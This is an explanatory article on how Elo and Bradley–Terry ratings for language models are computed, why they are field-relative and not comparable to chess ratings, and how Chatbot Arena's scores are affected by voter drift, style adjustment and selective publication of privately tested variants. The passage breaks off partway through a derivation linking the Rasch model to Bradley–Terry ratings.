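# How reliable Elo-style ratings and automated benchmarks are for language models, and when they can be compared with human ratings

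## How ratings are computed and what they leave undetermined

An Elo rating is a number for a player's strength relative to other players in a two-sided contest. Arpad Elo devised the system for chess and described it in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978). On many public leaderboards, language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now have similar ratings. In a typical "game", two models answer the same request, and the model whose answer a judge prefers wins. The judge may be a person or another model.

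Whether a model's rating can be compared with a human's depends on whose results were used to compute it. The *field* of a set of ratings is the set of players, human or machine, whose results against each other produced those ratings. A rating is *field-relative* if it measures strength only in comparison with the other members of its field. Most ratings on model leaderboards are field-relative.

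Readers tend to interpret Elo ratings as they would in chess, where the numbers have a definite meaning. FIDE, the international chess federation, keeps a rating list with a floor of 1400. In March 2024, close to 70,000 players were rated above 2000 and about 350,000 below it, according to *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300 000 players*. Rare Pike's *The Elo Rating System* gives 2200 as typical of a Candidate Master and 2500 as typical of a grandmaster. The player ranked 100th in the world was rated 2628 in November 2025, according to *Keymer Storms To No. 4, Gukesh Back in Top 10* (2025), and FIDE counts only about 70 grandmasters at 2650 or more. So "2700" suggests the world elite to anyone who follows chess. That meaning comes entirely from the people on the list and the games they played, not from the formula.

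### The Elo formula and its update rule

Take two players with ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$. Count a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A's expected score in a game against B is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

The predicted probability of winning depends only on the difference between the two ratings. It is 0.5 when the ratings are equal, 0.64 with a lead of 100 points, 0.76 with 200, and 0.91 with 400, which is odds of ten to one. Any scale on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds is an *Elo scale*.

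FIDE's regulations (2023) use a printed table instead of the formula. The two agree at the gaps that matter here, where the table gives .64 for a lead of 99 to 106 points and .76 for 198 to 206. They differ slightly at larger gaps (at 400 points, the table gives .92 and the formula .91). An older handbook text, FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, describes the formula as a close approximation.

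After each game the ratings move:

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

Here $S_A$ is the score A actually got, and $K$ sets how far one game can shift a rating. Suppose A has 1500, B has 1400 and $K$ is 20. A is the favourite, so it gains only 20 × (1 − 0.64) = 7.2 points if it wins but drops 12.8 if it loses. If both players have the same $K$, B's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction, so the average rating of the field stays the same.

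FIDE sets $K$ at 40 for newcomers and most juniors, at 20 for established players who have never reached 2400, and at 10 for those who have. According to the older handbook text, a rating turns over in about 75 games when $K$ is 10 and about 30 games when $K$ is 25. A high $K$ therefore lets a rating keep up with a fast-improving teenager, but also makes it fluctuate more. Each update needs only the two players' current ratings and the result, with no archive of past games. These properties make the system sensible for a worldwide sport whose players get better and worse.

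### Fitting all the results at once

The *Bradley–Terry model* makes the same assumption about pairs of players but gets from results to ratings by another route. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. Each player $i$ has a single strength $\gamma_i > 0$, and

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}$$

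A player with twice another's strength wins two games in three. Substituting $\gamma_i = 10^{R_i/400}$ turns this relationship into Elo's formula, so both methods can use the same scale.

Elo's rule walks through the games one at a time. A Bradley–Terry fit takes the whole record and looks for the ratings under which that record was most probable, a procedure that statisticians call maximum likelihood. Setting the derivative of the log-probability to zero yields one condition per player:

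$$\sum_{\text{games of } i} (S_i - E_i) = 0$$

Each player's predicted total score must equal their actual total. The bracketed term is the correction that Elo's rule multiplies by $K$. Elo's rule applies it once after each game, whereas the fit adjusts all the ratings together until each player's corrections sum to zero. The fit has no $K$ to choose, and the order of the games doesn't affect it because a sum is the same in any order.

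The price is an assumption that every player had one fixed strength throughout the record. For a child learning chess this is plainly false. For a language model whose weights nobody touches it is close to true, and that was the argument in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the post in which the research group LMSYS explained why its site for voting on chatbot answers was moving from Elo's rule to Bradley–Terry. The group held the full history of games, and most of the models did not change. (Some did. A company can alter a hosted model without notice, so LMSYS began to treat dated versions of GPT-4 as separate players.)

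### What the order of games does to an Elo rating

In *Elo Uncovered* (2023), Boubdir, Kim and colleagues tested how the order of games affects Elo ratings. They simulated 1,000 games between two models, with one model's chance of winning set at 51%, 55% or 60%. They gave both models a starting rating of 1400 and applied Elo's update rule to each game in turn. Then they shuffled the results and recalculated the ratings, up to 10,000 times. Because the results themselves stayed the same, any difference between runs came from their order alone.

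Boubdir and colleagues found that the ratings were stable when the stronger model won at least 60% of the time. When its win rate was closer to 50%, a single run could rank the weaker model first, and a larger $K$ made this worse. Ratings averaged over at least 100 shuffles of the match order were stable, and they recommended using at least that many.

By a rough calculation, when two closely matched players meet repeatedly under Elo's rule with $K = 16$, the gap between their ratings fluctuates around its correct value with a standard deviation of about 50 points. A 60% win rate corresponds to a gap of 70 points, 55% to a gap of 35, and 51% to a gap of 7. So at a 51% win rate, the last few dozen games largely determine which player has the higher rating at the end.

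Human judgments of real models produced similar results. Flan-T5-XXL beat the smaller Flan-T5-XL in 64% of comparisons and stayed ahead when $K$ or the order of the comparisons changed. Two sizes of Dolly, another open model, split their comparisons 51 to 49, and their ratings were volatile when computed from a single ordering.

Chance also makes ratings unreliable when win rates are near 50%, whatever order the games are in. If the better model's true win rate is 51%, it will win fewer than half of 1,000 games about one time in four. Shuffling the games or fitting a Bradley–Terry model doesn't correct this.

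Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Unraveled*, doubted that shuffling was enough to solve even the ordering problem. They averaged Elo ratings over 10,000 shuffles of 2,858 comparisons among 11 models, repeated the procedure, and found that a pair of models ranked differently the second time. The pair's ratings must have been nearly equal, since averaging over that many shuffles reduces the random variation to about a point. But a leaderboard that shows ranks would still have given two different rankings from the same data.

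Their comparison gave mixed results. In the Chatbot Arena record, they looked at triples of models in which the first usually beat the second and the second usually beat the third. The Bradley–Terry ranking kept that order in 77% of them, and the Elo ranking in 68%. But Elo better predicted games held back from the fit, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.90, against 0.82 for Bradley–Terry. Some models in that record had far more games than others, and the Bradley–Terry fit overrated models with very lopsided results. On the smaller record, where every model had about the same number of games, the two methods tied at 0.87. The stronger argument for Bradley–Terry is that two people who run the same fit on the same record get the same ratings.

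Later leaderboards have mostly chosen Bradley–Terry over Elo. *SciArena* (2025), an evaluation platform for questions about scientific literature, did so because Elo is sensitive to the order of comparisons. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the code behind Chatbot Arena's current successor, also uses Bradley–Terry. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) describes the usual practice as fitting Bradley–Terry and reporting the result as Elo, so an "Elo score" on a model leaderboard is usually a Bradley–Terry rating on an Elo scale.

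### Why the same results fit 1500 and 2900

Suppose A beats B in 64% of their games, B beats C in 64% of theirs, and A and C never play each other. Odds of 64 to 36 are 16/9, and 400 × log₁₀(16/9) is 99.95, so each rating gap is about 100 points. The two gaps add up to 200 points, so A should score about 76% against C. The same result can be calculated without ratings, because odds multiply under this model. A's odds against C are 16/9 × 16/9 = 256/81, which is equivalent to a score of about 76%.

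Now for the ratings themselves.

| | A | B | C | A against B | B against C | A against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First list | 1500 | 1400 | 1300 | 64% | 64% | 76% |
| Second list | 2900 | 2800 | 2700 | 64% | 64% | 76% |
| Third list | 100 | 0 | −100 | 64% | 64% | 76% |

All three lists fit the results equally well because the results determine only the differences between ratings. Someone has to choose the baseline, here 1500. A million games per pair would be enough to estimate each difference to within a point, but the choice of 1500 would be just as arbitrary.

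Fang and colleagues describe two usual ways of setting the overall level of the ratings. One is to choose the average, for instance by making the ratings sum to zero. The other is to choose an *anchor*, a player whose rating is fixed in advance and used as the reference for the others. Kargi and Salinas centre their scale on 1500. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) rate successive versions of models during training and set one reference version to zero. The chess site Lichess starts everyone at 1500 because that is the recommended starting value for the rating system it uses. FIDE describes the chess scale as "an arbitrary one" in its regulations. If Kargi and Salinas had centred their scale on 2800, their models would have ratings like those of chess grandmasters, but every predicted win rate would be the same.

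Adding the same number of points to every rating leaves expected scores unchanged, but stretching or compressing the ratings changes them. In March 2024 FIDE raised every rating below 2000 by 40% of its distance from 2000, so a 1500 became a 1700. The order of the players stayed the same, but two players below 2000 who had been 100 points apart were now 60 apart, and the stronger one's expected score fell from 64% to about 58%. Game results can be used to check whether such a change was right, but not whether it would be right to add 1,000 points to everyone's rating.

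The 76% for A against C may also be wrong, since it comes from the model and not from any game between them. If they played and C won most of the games, the results would be *intransitive*: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which no single ranking can reproduce. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to rock–paper–scissors, for example, gives all three options the same rating and predicts 50% for every pairing, although one option always beats the other. Some misfit is likely in any large group of models. Fifty models form 1,225 pairings, each with its own win rate, and the fit has only 49 free parameters to describe them.

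A player who has won every game has no finite best-fitting rating, because raising the rating always makes the record a little more probable. Practical systems use a convention to keep the rating finite. FIDE adds two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800 to every newcomer's results, so someone who wins all five games against real opponents rated 1800 counts as having scored 6 out of 7 and enters the list at 2109. Model leaderboards often add a small mathematical penalty on extreme ratings instead. If a model beats nearly everything on its list, the size of its published lead can depend heavily on which convention is used.

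### Fields with no player in common

A second group of players, X, Y and Z, who have never played the first group, could have the same pattern of results among themselves and the same chosen average, so that X is rated 1500, as A is. X may still be far stronger than A, or may lose almost every game to C. If 1,000 points were added to the ratings of X, Y and Z alone, the ratings would still fit every game played. Each group of players without a link to the others has its own undetermined constant, which is why Fang and colleagues list a connected network of comparisons as a necessary condition for a global ranking.

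*ResponseRank* (2025), a method for learning the strength of preferences, faces the same limit when comparing texts. If people compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data provide no basis for comparing a poem with a piece of code. Raychev and colleagues had separate sets of ratings from different AI judges, and they warn against simply subtracting a rating in one set from a rating in another.

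Chess players often have different ratings on different sites because each site sets its own zero point. Lichess tells its users that ratings only compare players within one pool and do not carry over to other sites. Chessiverse, a company that offers chess programs of graded strength, reports a general consensus that the same person's rating is about 200 to 300 points higher on Lichess than on Chess.com.

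Ratings from separate fields can be compared if the fields share players. If C also plays X, Y and Z, then C has a rating in each field, and the difference between the two ratings converts one scale to the other, a method called *linking*. The conversion can be no more precise than the results behind it. If the only games connecting the fields are twenty between C and X that end ten-all, every comparison between the fields is uncertain by roughly 160 points either way. Linking also requires C to play equally well in both settings, and ratings can shift with the mix of opponents.

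### What a confidence interval covers

Leaderboards often print an interval beside each rating, commonly computed with the bootstrap. The analyst draws a new record of the same length at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and refits the ratings. This is repeated many times; *SciArena* used 100 rounds and Raychev and colleagues used 200. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the refitted ratings. In the worked example, 1,000 games at 64% would put the gap between A and B between 78 and 123 points, and 10,000 games would narrow that to about 93 to 107.

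Such an interval estimates how far the ratings might have moved by chance if the same players had met again in the same kind of games before the same judges. Raychev and colleagues state explicitly that their intervals do not cover new answers from the models, repeated training runs, a different judge or a redesigned tournament. Their method also treats each comparison as independent evidence, although many comparisons share a prompt or an answer.

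Bootstrap intervals also fail to capture a judge's consistent bias. If a judge always favours long answers, it favours them in every resample, so the interval stays narrow around a distorted rating. Kargi and Salinas make this point about their own bootstrap errors. Daynauth and colleagues quote a Chatbot Arena interval of a little over two points either way, and note that it guarantees nothing about how a model would fare against models it has not been compared with.

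The interval also doesn't account for the choice of zero point. An anchor's rating stays fixed between refits, so its interval has zero width, and the widths of the other players' intervals depend on which anchor is chosen. Fang and colleagues relay a recommendation to fix the average rating instead, because this minimizes the variance. With either method, "2800 ± 5" on a leaderboard describes a model's distance from other models.

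### Voters, rated players and anchors

People can contribute to a model's rating in three ways, and only two of them connect it to human ability.

A *voter* chooses between two models' answers but receives no rating. The fit uses only which model won and which lost, not the voter's skill. Kargi and Salinas use "human Elo" for ratings computed from people's votes, to distinguish them from ratings computed from the verdicts of an *AI judge*, a language model that chooses in a person's place. The term is reasonable, but readers could easily mistake it for a rating of people.

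People can instead be rated players, who join the same pool as the model and are rated by the same rule from the same kind of contest. If a chess program plays 200 games against club players with known ratings, the results measure the difference in rating between the program and those players, with ordinary sampling error.

Finally, an anchor's rating can come from games against people, as it does at Chessiverse. The company's programs play many games against one another to determine their relative strengths. A few also get ratings by playing on Lichess, and the company scales the other programs' ratings to match. This ties every program's rating to games against people, though most of the programs don't need to play on Lichess themselves.

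A rating is *human-calibrated* if measured results link it to the performance of identified people. Either people play in the rated pool themselves, or the pool includes an anchor that earned its rating against people. An anchor whose rating was chosen rather than measured does not provide this link, and neither do votes, however many there are. The people must be identified because the link is to particular players under particular conditions, such as Lichess users at fast time controls, and not to humans in general.

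Using an anchor is also the more fragile of the two methods. Chessiverse concedes that any such mapping "will always be flawed in one way or another". Its method assumes that a program rated 100 points above another in games among programs would have the same advantage against people, and games among programs cannot test that assumption.

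## Chatbot Arena, where people vote but are not rated

Chatbot Arena is the best-known leaderboard where people vote but are not rated. LMSYS published its first ranking in May 2023, from about a week of votes, and an open model called Vicuna-13B led with a rating of 1,169. The site has since become a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard ranked 427 models using 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527, ten models were rated 1,501 or higher, and Vicuna-13B had fallen to 393rd.

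### From a prompt to a score

A visitor types a prompt, and two models picked by the platform answer it side by side with their names hidden. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting that the left answer is better, the right answer is better, the two tie, or both are bad. The names appear only after the vote. Arena calls each contest a battle, and its *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) still describes this routine.

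Since a redesign in May 2025, visitors can continue the conversation after they vote. Two new models then answer the next message, and both receive the winning answer as part of the conversation. About 30% of the votes in LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers April to July 2025, came from these later rounds. Google's Gemini models won less often in these rounds, though the drop was smaller when the earlier answers also came from Gemini models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won more often. A model's score therefore depends partly on which models wrote the earlier answers.

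According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena added another source of votes in March 2026 by turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles, and it has counted those votes since 12 May. These voters can only pick a side or skip, and Arena discards the skips. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if a model from the same company had answered the earlier turns of the chat. To keep these biases from affecting the ratings, Arena added a term for each one to its rating fit.

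Arena also removes some votes before fitting its ratings. When it tightened its filters in July 2025, the rule against over-used prompts removed about 10% of all votes, and the rule against prompts that try to make a model reveal its name removed less than 4%. Since September 2025, Arena has also dropped votes from people whose choices look statistically arbitrary. It fits a Bradley–Terry model to the remaining votes, as its *FAQ* explains, and gives rarer kinds of battle more weight.

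The last step sets the level of the scale by fixing one model's rating as an anchor. In LMArena's graphs from mid-2025, the anchor was Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from December 2023, fixed at 1114.

### What a score near 1500 means

If Arena still uses that anchor, a score of 1,527 puts Gemini 4 Carbon 413 points above Mixtral 8x7B. The Elo formula converts this lead into an expected score of about 92%, counting a tie as half a win. The score can only be used to predict results like this one, against Mixtral and the other 425 models. Its level depends on the choice of 1114 for Mixtral, so it has no meaning on the chess scale.

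No person has a rating on Arena's scale either. To get one, people would have to answer visitors' prompts and have their answers judged in the same blind votes as the models' answers. Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, restrict the leaderboard to publicly available foundation models (general-purpose models that companies build products on).

The score measures how often voters prefer a model's answers to other models', on the prompts the voters submit. In mid-2025, 26% of new prompts involved coding, 12% creative writing and 7% mathematics, and slightly more than half of the data was in English. A different mix of prompts could change the models' order. In the separate table that Arena (2026) publishes for software and IT prompts, Gemini 4 Carbon leads by 1 point instead of 7.

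A vote also records which reply someone prefers, whether or not it is correct. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, because they don't know, can judge which reply is clearer but often can't tell which is right.

The gaps at the top of the table are small in practice. The leader is 26 points above the tenth model, which gives it an expected score of 54% in battles between the two, counting a tie as half a win.

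### Length, formatting and the style adjustment

Long answers can look thorough, and headings and bold type make an answer easier to skim. If voters reward these features for their own sake, a company can raise its model's score by making the model wordier. Arena's remedy is to put the features into the fit. LMArena's published code does this with an extension of the Bradley–Terry model. For a single feature $x$, such as length, the idea is

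$$\log_{10}\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = \frac{R_A - R_B}{400} + \beta\,(x_A - x_B)$$

Here $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the lengths of the two answers in a battle, and $\beta$ is the weight that voters in general seem to give to length. The fit estimates $\beta$ and all the ratings together. LMArena's released data include the length and formatting counts this requires.

Suppose A beats B in 60% of battles and usually writes longer answers. An ordinary fit puts A 70 points ahead. If the estimate of $\beta$ makes A's extra length worth 40 points, the adjusted fit puts A 30 points ahead and predicts that A would win 54% of battles in which the two answers were equally long. The fit can separate length from strength because each model's answers vary in length. If models across the leaderboard win more often when their answers are longer than usual for them, the estimate of $\beta$ is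 positive.

LMArena found in mid-2025 that the style weights had been fairly stable over time, though they vary between kinds of task. In August 2025 it noticed that style affected votes differently on its search leaderboard, so it went back to showing unadjusted scores there by default while it studied the effect.

The adjustment treats length as a distraction, which is debatable. A longer answer may win because it includes a step that the shorter one leaves out, and then the correction removes credit that the model earned. The adjustment also corrects only for length and formatting, so any votes won by flattery or a confident tone stay in the score. An adjusted score is best read as an estimate of how people would vote if both answers had the same length and layout.

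### Stricter voters, unchanged models

Voters can also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this on Arena's public record of votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only battles between fixed models, meaning dated versions that companies publish as unchanging and open models with a single published set of weights. This left 1,260,967 blind votes on 2,231 pairs of models, and they looked for trends within each pair. Since neither model had changed, any trend had to come from the voters, their prompts or the platform.

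For a given pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least fifty votes in each of two periods, May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, and overall it went from 15.5% to 23.3%. The share of votes for one answer or the other fell correspondingly, while the share of ordinary ties barely changed.

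Voters who did choose an answer kept favoring the stronger model of a pair at about the same rate. It won about two thirds of these decisive votes, and in 2024 its share had a trend of 0.00 points a month. That share may still have changed by up to 1.9 points in either direction between January and mid-August 2024 (the 95% interval), while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The evidence for 2023 is weaker, and the stronger model's share fell by up to 9.4 points in the first months, when there were few votes and a small set of early models.

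Harder questions from users do not appear to fully explain the rise. After Chen and colleagues adjusted for the language of the prompt, for code and mathematics, and for seven labels of difficulty, the rise was still 1.63 points a month. On easy English prompts with no follow-up, it was 1.30. The trend was positive in all 28 versions of their analysis, ranging from 0.97 to 2.61 points a month.

Individual voters became stricter too. Among those whom Chen and colleagues could follow for at least a month, the rise was 1.90 points a month. Newcomers were also stricter from their first recorded vote if they arrived later. (The record identifies voters by network address, so a "voter" may sometimes be a household or an office.)

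The direction of the effect looks solid, but its size is less certain. The record contains no prompt text, so prompts may have become harder in ways that the labels miss. A company can also change how it serves a model without changing the model itself, for instance by altering its hidden instructions. Chen and colleagues checked 40 models for signs of this in the length of their answers, and only 8 passed their stability test. Pairs drawn from those eight still showed a rise of 1.16 points a month, so the true rate may be nearer one point a month than two.

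Visitors to the site would not have noticed this, because the models improved at the same time. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against an average model from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across all battles, including those with new models, went from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024.

#### Why a rating cannot show whether an answer was good enough

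In their own rating fit, Chen and colleagues count "both are bad" as a tie, with half a win for each model. The resulting rating therefore doesn't measure whether either answer was acceptable. If A wins 40 of 100 battles, B wins 20, and the other 40 are ties between two good answers, A scores 60% and leads by 70 points. A's score and lead would be the same if those 40 ties were "both are bad" votes, even though visitors would have received no usable answer in those battles.

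If every model on the list became worse by the same amount, the ratings could stay the same. A draw in this kind of evaluation changes both models' ratings, and *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines what a draw should mean.

Rising standards among voters can change the gaps between ratings. Suppose the stronger model wins two thirds of decisive votes. If 64% of all votes are decisive, it scores 61% overall and leads by about 75 points. If "both are bad" votes then grow until only 50% are decisive, it scores 58% and leads by about 58 points. The gap shrinks by about 17 points even though the stronger model still wins two thirds of decisive votes.

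To correct for this, Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly drift in "both are bad" votes from pairs that did not involve a given model, and subtracted it from that model's own results. For 18 models with many votes, the average trend fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A platform that kept a few unchanged models in circulation could therefore publish a corrected rate of acceptable answers beside its ratings. Chen and colleagues also suggest asking voters separately which answer is better and whether each one is acceptable.

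### Private tests and selective publication

Companies can test models on Arena under anonymous labels before releasing them. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined who benefited from this and other platform rules. They combined data on 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers from January 2024 to April 2025. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

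They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. A company did not have to publish the scores of the variants it dropped. Suppose it tests $N$ variants, and each estimated rating $\hat\beta_k$ is the variant's true strength plus some error from the limited number of votes. If the company publishes only the highest, then

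$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\hat\beta_1, \dots, \hat\beta_N)\right] > \mathbb{E}[\hat\beta_k]$$

for any $N$ of 2 or more. The winner is partly the best variant and partly the luckiest. To show this on the live site, Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice under different labels. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

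Arena replied that the two scores for the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes only its best result exploits ordinary noise.

Arena's stronger objection was to the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues gave two figures from their simulations, about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena replied that such figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ in strength, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

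A rough calculation supports Arena's figure for variants of equal strength. With 3,000 votes, about a third of them ties, chance gives a rating a standard deviation of about 5 points. The best of 50 equal variants will on average score 2.25 standard deviations, or about 11 points, above the mean. With 27 variants and 1,000 votes each, the minimum in Arena's current rules, the gain would be about 18 points. That gain would have moved the fifth-placed model to second on the November 2026 leaderboard.

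Real variants do differ in strength. In Arena's view, a company that uses votes to find its best model has made a real improvement, and the model deserves its higher score. Singh and colleagues think the company may only have found the variant that best suits Arena's voters. Llama 4 is a good example of their concern, because the version Meta placed on the leaderboard was not the one it released to the public. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference.

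#### Uneven sampling and access to data

Some models also appeared in far more battles than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, while the highest figure for the small company Reka was 3.3%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, because visitors want good answers. Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired.

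More battles bring a company more prompts from real users, which it can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. (The two sides clashed over the share of open models, but their totals are close: Singh and colleagues' figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, and Arena's own figure was 40.9%.)

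To test how much such data help, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on mixtures with different amounts of Arena data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, while other tasks gained little. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and an AI judge, with no human votes. This is a fair objection to treating the result as a gain on the live leaderboard. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between the two, but a close match among models that weren't trained for the test may not show how much a specially trained model would gain with human voters. The experiment does make it plausible that companies can train for this kind of contest without making their models better in general.

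#### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations, and Arena has adopted some of them.

| Recommendation by Singh and colleagues | Arena's rules in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every model tested, with no withdrawals | Companies may withdraw an unreleased model during testing, and Arena shares the results with them privately |
| Cap the number of private variants, for example at three at a time | Companies may test several variants, with no stated maximum |
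| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No quotas |
| Choose pairings so as to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | A public list |

In July 2025 Arena also began to give rarer battles more weight, which it says keeps the scores unbiased however often each model is sampled. Weighting can correct for a model's small share of the battles, but Arena acknowledges that it makes the scores less precise, and it does not correct for unequal access to prompts. The April version of Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still gave more frequent sampling of new and leading models as an example of a permitted adjustment, but the current version no longer mentions it.

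Two other changes address private testing more directly. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of any anonymously tested model as "preliminary" until the model receives enough new votes after its release. Arena's reply had proposed this label only for cases with more than ten variants in parallel, so the rule now covers more models, but it doesn't specify a number of votes, whereas the reply had promised a threshold of 2,000. If a model appears on the leaderboard before its release, the company must now confirm in writing that it will release the same model, which addresses what happened with Llama 4. Companies can still publish results selectively, but the effect on a score should fade as new votes accumulate, so preliminary scores deserve the most suspicion.

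### How few votes can decide first place

Removing a very small number of votes can also change which model ranks first, a finding Chen and colleagues cite from *Dropping just a handful of preferences can change top large language model rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2026).

A few votes can decide which of two nearly level models ranks higher. If the model with the 1-point lead on Arena's software table has 10,000 votes there, deleting about 30 of its wins would lower its score by roughly a point and erase the lead. Those 30 votes are about one in 100,000 of the table's 3,086,586 votes.

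Those 30 votes would have to be chosen deliberately. Losing 30 at random would hardly matter, and a confidence interval describes that kind of random variation. The result is therefore not evidence that anyone has manipulated the leaderboard, but it does mean that small decisions about which votes to keep can change the order of closely rated models. Arena's filters remove far more than a handful of votes. When Arena applied them more consistently in January 2026, the rankings changed only slightly, though scores based on fewer votes could move more.

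Arena now shows each model's rank beside its score, along with a "rank spread" from the best to the worst rank that the confidence intervals allow. The spread is more useful than the plain rank because models with different ranks can be nearly tied. In November 2026, the models in seventh to tenth place had scores of 1,503, 1,502, 1,502 and 1,501, and a 2-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 50.3%.

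## Test answers and AI judges turned into Elo scores

Chatbot Arena doesn't rate its voters, but its scores depend on their choices. Researchers compute other Elo scores without human votes, using models' answers to a test or the verdicts of an AI judge.

### From shared questions to wins and losses

*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 language models on questions about maintaining industrial equipment. A typical question lists sensor readings from a machine, such as a chiller, and asks for the most likely fault or the best repair. The questions are multiple choice with an answer key, so the ratings don't depend on a judge.

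To turn the answers into games, De Silva and colleagues compared every pair of models on every question. A model won if it was right and the other was wrong. They discarded ties, where both were right or both were wrong. The 29 models form 406 pairs, so 5,180 questions give about 2.1 million comparisons, of which about 70% were ties. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the other 633,252, with the average rating set at 1500. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 1727, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 1698 and GPT-5.4 with 1692.

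### Why equal accuracy can give different gaps

Suppose model A answers 90% of the questions correctly and model B answers 80%. With ties discarded, A's lead depends only on the questions that one of them gets right and the other gets wrong. In a fit with just these two models,

$$R_A - R_B = 400 \log_{10}\frac{a}{b}$$

where $a$ is the share of questions that only A gets right and $b$ is the share that only B gets right. The difference $a - b$ is always 10 percentage points, but the ratio depends on how far the two models fail on the same questions.

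| How the errors overlap | Only A right | Only B right | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B never fail on the same question | 20% | 10% | 120 |
| Errors are independent | 18% | 8% | 141 |
| B also fails on most questions that A fails | 12% | 2% | 311 |
| B also fails on every question that A fails | 10% | 0% | no upper limit |

In the last row, A's rating, like that of the chess player who has never lost a game, is finite only by convention. Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) warn in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* that maximum-likelihood ratings can be unstable even when the results only come close to this pattern.

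How ties are counted matters just as much. If each tie counted as half a win, A would score 55% against B in every row and lead by 35 points.

DiagnosticIQ's top three models show the effect of overlapping errors in real data. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 77.4% of the questions correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 76.6% and GPT-5.4 75.3%. The 0.8-point gap in accuracy between Claude and Gemini became 29 Elo points, while the larger 1.3-point gap between Gemini and GPT became only 6. All three models answered the same questions, so this mismatch must come from how their errors overlap with each other's and with those of the other models.

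The order of the models is much less sensitive than the gaps. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting, includes a proposition that Bradley–Terry ratings and average win rates rank models identically when all of them face the same tasks. If ties count as half a win, the average win rate in turn ranks models exactly by accuracy. De Silva and colleagues discarded ties, so their two rankings could have differed, but the correlation between Elo and accuracy was still 0.993. (They call this macro accuracy, an average over 16 types of equipment, but the figures listed beside the ratings are plain accuracy.)

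Hariri and colleagues compared 72 ranking methods on four mathematics competitions of 30 questions each, with 20 models making 80 attempts at every question. They measured each method's agreement with the accuracy ranking by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau averaged 0.93 to 0.95 across the methods, and 19 to 34 of them, depending on the competition, gave exactly the accuracy order. With one attempt per question, even the best method reached only 0.78 to 0.86. Making more attempts per question improves a ranking's reliability more than using a more sophisticated formula does.

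Some conversions discard even more information. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats each whole benchmark as a match, which the model with the higher score wins. A lead of 0.1 percentage points therefore counts as much as a lead of 30. A model with no reported score on a benchmark plays no match there, so a company could protect its model's rating by reporting only the benchmarks where it scores well.

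### When question difficulty cancels out

De Silva and colleagues recommend reporting Elo beside accuracy because it "handles question-difficulty heterogeneity automatically" and so depends less on the mix of questions. There is a real mathematical result behind this, which *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) derives from the Rasch model, a standard model of test-taking. In the Rasch model, a test-taker $i$ with ability $\lambda_i$ passes a question of difficulty $\delta$ with probability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\delta)$. If the answers of $i$ and $j$ are independent once ability and difficulty are fixed, then

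$$\frac{P(\text{only } i \text{ is right})}{P(\text{only } j \text{ is right})} = \frac{\lambda_i\,\delta}{\lambda_j\,\delta} = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_j}$$

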